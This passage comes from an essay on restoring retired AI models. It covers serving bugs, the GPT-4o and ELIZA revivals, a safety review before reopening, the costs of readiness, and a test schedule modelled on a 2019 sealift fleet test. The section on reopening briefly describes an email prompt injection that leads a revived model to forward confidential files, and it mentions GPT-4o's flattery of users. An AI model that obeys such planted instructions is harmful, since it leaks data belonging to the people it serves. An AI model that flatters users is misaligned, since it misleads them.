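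The third fault was the hardest to find. To save time, the software used a shortcut to pick out the most probable tokens, and on Google's chips a compiler fault sometimes made it drop the most probable one. Whether this happened depended on the batch size and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. In December 2024 the engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the compiler fault. Deleting an old patch from an archived model's software could also expose a hidden fault.

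On its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic confirmed on 12 September that one of the faults had affected Claude 3 Opus, then about eighteen months old. It reversed the faulty change for that model the same day, eight days after doing so for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests had not detected the problems users were reporting, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that would have helped. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) was struck by an apparent lack of simple automatic tests for individual routines. Such tests would suit an archive because they are small and have definite results.

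Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests and began running them continuously on the live service. It had new trouble in the spring of 2026, described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the weights and the serving stack were unaffected. The faults were in the products built around them, chiefly Claude Code, its programming tool:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
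- On 26 March it tried to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for an hour. A mistake cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

The second mistake got past human and automated reviewers, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the mistake when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. A developer could likewise use a current model to review the software around an old one.

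Both episodes support letting in a few users before everyone else. The best first users are those who used the model heavily when it was first in service, because they know how it used to respond. Some will complain about faults that aren't there, since memory is unreliable and they may remember the old answers as better than they were. The developer can check these complaints by showing the users pairs of old and new answers without saying which is which. If they can't tell the two apart more often than chance, their complaints probably have another cause.

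The last step needs its own tests because a busy service uses larger batches and more machines than a trial does. A fault like the one in August 2025, which at first affected under 1% of requests, could easily go unnoticed among a hundred users. Engineers should widen access slowly enough to link a rise in complaints to the latest change, and keep the previous setup ready to restore.

### Two very different restorations

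OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT within days in August 2025, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. Developers had been able to use the model through OpenAI's API throughout, so the engineers who ran it were still at work and its serving stack was still running. OpenAI mostly had to put an option back on a menu and find enough processors, so the quick return is weak evidence that a model that has been fully shut down would be easy to restore.

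The second withdrawal, in February 2026, was gradual because OpenAI let business and education customers keep using the model inside their customised assistants until 3 April. Neither case shows whether OpenAI could restart GPT-4o after years in cold storage.

ELIZA was much harder to bring back. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program at MIT in the mid-1960s, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Copies in other programming languages spread widely, but the original code seemed lost until researchers found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. A group that included Jeff Shrager and Rupert Lane typed it in, supplied some missing functions and got it working in December 2024 on an emulated IBM 7094, the type of computer Weizenbaum had used.

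| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | ELIZA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time out of use | Days, and only in ChatGPT | About sixty years |
| What survived | Everything, still running | A nearly complete printout |
| Machine | The developer's current servers | An emulated IBM 7094 |
| People who knew it | Still at the company | Weizenbaum had died in 2008 |
| Available reference outputs | Users' saved conversations | A conversation printed in 1966 |

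ELIZA shows that a program can survive the loss of its machine and its author, but it had advantages that a modern model lacks. People wrote its rules by hand, so a later programmer could work out from the surrounding code what a missing function had to do. Nobody could fill a gap in a model's weights that way. ELIZA also follows fixed rules, so the same inputs should produce the same replies, which makes a 1966 conversation a strict test of whether the restored program matches the original. A modern computer can easily emulate an IBM 7094, but emulating a frontier model's chips would be too slow to be practical.

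The ELIZA group found a fault that makes the program crash when someone types certain numbers, and left it in because it was part of the original. A developer restoring a model for historians or scientists should also keep the original faults. But if a fault hurt people, the developer can't leave it in when making the model available to the public.

### Reopening as a new safety decision

A restored model that passes every comparison is as safe as it was before it was stored, but that may no longer be safe enough. The developer trained it to resist the tricks people knew at the time, and users have since found many new ways to talk models out of their refusals. On this argument, an unchanged model becomes more dangerous to offer each year.

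Tessera and Janus raise this argument and reply that harmful text from a model no longer shocks the public, and that serious attackers want the most capable model they can get. Their example is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. The hackers depended on the newest agent tools, and older models could not have done the work. A developer that is still worried could give only researchers access to an old model and monitor them closely, or let the foundation that Tessera and Janus propose take on the legal responsibility.

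The reply doesn't cover attacks on the model's other users. If a company connects a revived model to its email, an outsider can send a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files. The attacker only needs a model that is easily fooled and has access to something valuable. An old model may well be the easiest target, and stronger open models don't reduce this risk. That risk is a good reason to bring old models back without tools at first.

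The reply doesn't cover GPT-4o either, because that model's record of flattery and lawsuits concerns how it talked to people. The first family sued in August 2025, after OpenAI had returned the model to subscribers. The claims in the lawsuits remain unproven, but anyone deciding whether to bring GPT-4o back today would have evidence that OpenAI's managers lacked when they gave in to the protests.

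Restoring GPT-4o exactly would also restore its flattery. Users who miss the model may want that, and researchers need it to study what went wrong. Researchers could get the exact copy under supervision, while the public gets a version with current safeguards, labeled as not identical to the original.

How the developer adds safeguards affects how much of the model's old behaviour survives. A separate filter can block a dangerous request without changing the model's other answers. A new safety instruction in the system prompt becomes part of every conversation, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a single line can lower a model's performance on unrelated work. A filter is the better choice where it is reliable. It may be unreliable for emotional dependence, because each message can look harmless even when months of conversation are harmful. Limits on long sessions, or on who can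 open an account, might work better for that problem.

A safety review before reopening should cover at least these points:

- What people have learned about the model since it retired, including complaints and court cases.
- How it responds to current attacks, as well as to the tests it passed years ago.
- Which of its original filters still exist, and whether their replacements work with it.
- Who will use it now, and what tools and private data it will be able to reach.

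The people who want the model back shouldn't make the final decision alone, because angry customers or a fault in the newest model may tempt them to approve it quickly. Someone else should be able to refuse, or to allow only a few researchers to use the model while everyone else waits. Tessera and Janus point out that by the time a model returns from a long absence, its users have formed new habits and moved to other tools. They use this to argue against withdrawing models at all, but it is also a reason not to rely on an old approval when bringing one back.

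## How much readiness to pay for, and how to test it

How long it takes to restore a retired model depends largely on what upkeep the developer paid for while nobody needed it. The developer can leave the files in cold storage, start the model occasionally to check that it still runs, keep it on warm standby, or never take it out of service. The navy had similar options for its ships, which it could keep in Ordinary, as guardships or in commission.

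### The price of each level

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 2 TB, so three copies take up 6 TB. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing all three costs 6,000 × $0.02 × 12 = $1,440 a year.

Keeping one replica (a single working copy of the model) loaded costs about $420,000 a year before staff, nearly 300 times the cost of storage. That figure assumes 16 accelerators at $3 per accelerator-hour, running all year (16 × $3 × 8,760). Spread over 16 accelerators, the weights take up 125 GB on each, so each needs more memory than that to leave room for users' text.

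A test start is much cheaper, because the developer needs the hardware only briefly. Three days on 16 accelerators cost about $3,500. If an engineer costs $2,000 a day, a week's work by two engineers adds $20,000, so most of the cost is staff time.

| Level | Time to return | Yearly cost for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Cold storage | Unknown; perhaps weeks, or months if engineers must port the model | $1,440 |
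| Cold storage with a yearly test start | About a week, if nothing has broken since the last test | $25,000 |
| Warm standby, accelerators borrowed when needed | About an hour | $126,000 |
| Warm standby, weights loaded | Minutes | $547,000 |
| Continued service on two replicas | None | $967,000, less what customers pay |

The storage and rental prices are round figures for cloud services, and the staffing figures are invented. The last three rows include a quarter of an engineer's time for patches and repairs. A developer that owns its data centres pays less for each accelerator-hour, but it can't use those chips for other work during that time.

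A guardship could keep a quarter of her crew, but a model can't stay loaded on a quarter of its accelerators because the weights wouldn't fit. In the table's third row, the developer instead keeps the serving stack patched and the weights on a nearby disk, and takes 16 accelerators from less urgent work when somebody needs the model. Loading the weights at ten gigabits a second takes under half an hour. The navy similarly took sailors from merchant ships, but had trouble finding enough for every ship. A developer would have the same trouble finding accelerators if it had to revive many models at once.

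### The dispute over linear costs

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise "roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". Tessera and Janus reply that a model with fewer users needs fewer processors, so retiring it frees little computing capacity, and that most of the burden is software upkeep.

These positions are closer than they look. The yearly cost of serving N models is roughly:

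total cost = (requests × cost per request) + (N × fixed cost per model)

If the same number of requests is spread over more models, the first part stays the same, as Tessera and Janus argue, and the second grows linearly with the number of models, as Anthropic claims. The two sides therefore disagree about the size of the fixed cost, and neither gives a figure for it.

Part of that fixed cost is hardware. If a model's few remaining users keep one replica busy only 1% of the time but expect immediate answers, the developer still needs the whole replica. Below some level of demand, then, the hardware needed stops falling. Tessera and Janus accept that Amazon's pay-per-request service may become uneconomical at low volumes, but they don't accept this for the dedicated capacity that customers pay for in advance.

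Splitting users among several models also takes more spare capacity. Suppose one model needs 100 replicas on average and 120 at busy times. If four equally popular models share the same users, and their busy times are unrelated, each might need 25 on average and 35 at busy times. The total rises from 120 to 140, or 17%. At a hundred times that scale, the same reasoning gives an increase of only about 2%, so the extra capacity matters little to a large developer.

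The software work probably grows more slowly than the number of models, because engineers can reuse much of what they do for one model on others with the same architecture. Maintaining twenty models built on four architectures should therefore take far less work than maintaining twenty that each have their own. Anthropic doesn't publish how many architectures its models use.

Tessera and Janus also cite figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. When Anthropic deprecated the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was in higher demand there than many newer models. They conclude that retiring it saved no money, because it brought in revenue. But Anthropic's stated reason for retirement is capacity, and a developer short of processors may earn more by giving them to a new model, even if the old one is profitable. OpenRouter's customers may also differ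 from Anthropic's customers in general.

Anthropic's claim is believable for a public service that answers immediately at any hour, but it is a weaker argument against offering any access at all. Opening a retired model for one week in every quarter would use 672 hours of hardware a year and cost about $32,000, a thirteenth of the cost of a year-round replica. Engineers would still have to maintain the software. Tessera and Janus suggest saving more by lowering the usage limits of customers who haven't used a model for a long time, which would free the capacity held for them.

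### Claude 3 Opus and the models retired after it

So far Anthropic has made one clear exception to its practice of withdrawing retired models. It kept Claude 3 Opus available after January 2026 to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers, and promised to grant those requests liberally. It chose this model partly because users and researchers were unusually fond of it, and partly because it was the company's best-aligned model when it came out in March 2024. Anthropic still describes the model as accessible and is not known to have ended the arrangement.

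No later model is known to have received the same treatment. Anthropic has since retired Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its schedule gives no way to apply for access to them. That alone is weak evidence, because the schedule doesn't mention the exception for Claude 3 Opus either. But Anthropic announced that exception in a separate post, and it doesn't appear to have published a similar post for these four models.

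The company had never promised to do so. In 2025 it had linked wider access to making that access cheaper and less complex to provide. It is unclear whether those costs have fallen since.

Claude 3 Opus is also the retired Anthropic model whose readiness is easiest to judge, because subscribers would soon notice if it stopped working. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Opus 4 would be just as easy to start.

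### The American ships called out in September 2019

The US government's reserve fleet of cargo ships shows what a serious readiness test can find. The ships wait in port to carry the army's equipment overseas in a war. In 2019 there were 61, with an average age of 44 years. They had small crews aboard and were supposed to be fully operational within 120 hours of an order.

A month before the test, *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* (Martin and Yardley, 2019) warned that the fleet's managers had started some ships several times and others rarely or never. It called the condition of the many ships that had not been started recently "a major unknown".

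US Transportation Command then held its largest test of the fleet. It ordered out 28 ships on Monday 16 September and five more by that Saturday. The maritime historian Mercogliano (2019), in *Turbo Activation*, sets out the results from the command's own report:

| Measure | Ships | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fit for use when the orders went out | 39 of 61 | 63.9% |
| Ready for sea on time | 27 of 33 ordered out | 81.8% |
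| Performed well enough at sea | – | 77.8% |
| All three shares multiplied together | – | 40.7% |

The target was 85%. The final figure is an estimate for the whole fleet, and it counts a ship that was a few hours late as a complete failure. Six ships were late. A tropical storm delayed two in Texas, and a third could not pass under a bridge. A faulty voyage recorder delayed the fourth by two days, a valve delayed the fifth by a few hours, and the sixth needed an extra inspection after a cabin fire. Counting the first three as ready, because nothing had broken aboard them, raises the fleet estimate only to about 45%.

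Most of the shortfall existed before the test began. Even if every ship ordered out had sailed on time and performed perfectly, the score would have been 63.9%, because 22 of the 61 ships already had faults that made them unfit for use. Six months earlier, officials had told Congress the number was 13.

Running the ships at sea also revealed faults that starting them at the dock could have missed. The fleet's newest large cargo ships had a design speed of 24 knots, but none of the four tested completed its speed run. Sheared bolts limited one to 18 knots, and hot cooling water limited another to 16.4.

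Finding crews was easier than many people had feared. The ships already had 333 mariners aboard, and recruiting the other 683 they needed was not very difficult, apart from weather delays. But the unions had advertised the jobs as ten-day voyages. In Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019), Mark Buzby, who ran the agency responsible for most of the ships, predicted trouble four to six months into a real emergency, when the first crews would want to go home. He estimated that a long operation would be short about 1,800 mariners. Engineers who understood steam engines were especially scarce because commercial shipping had almost stopped using steam. A developer that depends on old accelerators could also struggle to find engineers who understand them.

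A later test, during the COVID pandemic, had another weakness. According to gCaptain's *Turbo Activation*, every ship that sailed had a sister ship still in port that could supply parts and possibly crew. A full mobilisation would have used the sister ships too.

The US Defense Department's Inspector General found the fleet's routine reports inaccurate enough to make the military's assessment of the fleet unreliable. According to Defense Daily's *IG Finds MSC Did Not Accurately Report Surge Sealift Vessel Readiness*, the audit covered 15 ships in the 2017 and 2018 budget years and attributed the errors to reliance on the ships' contractors to report readiness. Contractors on the rest of the fleet used different definitions of readiness. The Navy Board had much the same problem with its dockyard officers.

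### A test schedule for stored models

Martin and Yardley recommended starting every ship within a set period and running it for several days, because a successful test of one ship doesn't prove that another is ready. The same rule makes sense for models, since each may depend on its own chips, patches and keys.

How often to test depends on how quickly things break. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that some change, such as a withdrawn driver or the loss of a key, stops a stored model from starting. Nobody finds out until the next test. If engineers repair each failure at once, the average chance that the model is broken when somebody needs it is:

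| Time between tests | Chance that the model is broken |
|---|---|
| Three months | 3% |
| One year | 10% |
| Two years | 19% |
| Five years | 40% |

A yearly test would therefore meet the sealift fleet's target of 85%, but a test every two years would not. If each repair takes 90 days, yearly testing only just reaches 85%. The 20% failure rate is a guess, but a developer could replace it with its own figure after a few rounds of testing.

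A reasonable schedule might look like this:

| Test | Which models | How often | Who runs it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File check | Every stored model | Monthly | The archive group | All fingerprints match and no part is missing |
| Cold start | Every model with a promised return time | Yearly, and after a change of chips or key holders | Engineers who have never run the model | It starts on time from the stored files and handover file, and its answers match the old ones within limits set before retirement |
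| Load run | The same models, straight after the cold start | Yearly | The same engineers | It serves the promised number of users at the promised speed for three days |
| Call-out | Half of those models, chosen by lot and started together | Every two years, without notice | An outside auditor | At least 85% start on time and complete a load run |

The load run is meant to catch faults like those that slowed the large cargo ships. The call-out would show whether the company has enough people and chips to revive several models at once. Separate tests could miss a shortage of staff, because the same two engineers could revive each model in turn. The call-out should also include getting the decryption keys from their holders. If a data-centre failure or an absent key holder causes a delay, the auditor should record the cause but still count the delay, because the same thing could happen in a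 real emergency.

Testing twenty retired models at $23,500 each would cost about $470,000 a year, only a little more than the hardware for one idle replica. Developers could recover some of the value by letting researchers use each model during its load run.

A model that fails the test should lose its "ready" status the same day. The developer then has 90 days to repair it and repeat the whole test. If the developer misses that deadline, it should publicly withdraw the promised return time and list the model as in cold storage only. The deadline should be shorter if the last compatible chips are about to become unavailable. The rule should be gentler for a model that starts correctly but a day late. In that case, the developer could promise a longer return time.

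The readiness score should include models with known faults. If the sealift report had left out the 22 unfit ships, its score would have been about 64% instead of 40.7%. A developer could get a much higher score in the same way by testing only the models it expects to pass.

The promise should stay modest. Martin and Yardley found that the military was paying to maintain equipment for outdated requirements, and that it wanted the ships sooner than the rest of the transport system could use them. A developer might similarly waste money maintaining an old search tool that no one will use again. If customers need two weeks to reconnect their own software, restoring the model within an hour gains them very little.

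### When warm standby is worth the money

Old models lose their value as a fallback much faster than warships such as *Royal William* did. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, its schedule already included five newer Opus models. A customer whose usual model fails will nearly always do better with one of those than with Opus 4.1.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Customers needed a replacement immediately, but all of Anthropic's other models were still available. Three days later the company retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on schedule, so it evidently didn't think it needed them as a reserve. A wider order might have made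 an older model more useful, unless it covered the retired models too.

The choice between warm standby and a yearly test can be put as a rough sum. Keeping the weights loaded costs about $520,000 a year more and brings the model back about a week sooner. If there is a 2% chance of needing the model in any year, the extra cost is worthwhile only when:

0.02 × 7 days × loss per day > $520,000

The loss would have to exceed about $3.7 million a day, or around $725,000 with borrowed accelerators, which is still a lot for a model that most customers have left. Newer models reduce both the chance that anyone will need the old one and the loss if it is unavailable.

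A few uses can still justify the expense. A hospital or bank may have approved one exact version for work that can't stop, and need months to approve another. That customer could pay for the standby, which would also show how much it values the model. Investigators who question a model daily for a court case or safety inquiry may need it loaded until they finish. A developer might also want the previous model available while it checks a new one for faults, though retiring the old model a few months later would give the same protection.

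Most researchers can wait a week, so a tested copy in cold storage is enough for them. Warm standby doesn't help people who are attached to an old model, because they want to talk to it now. They need the model to stay available, as Claude 3 Opus has.
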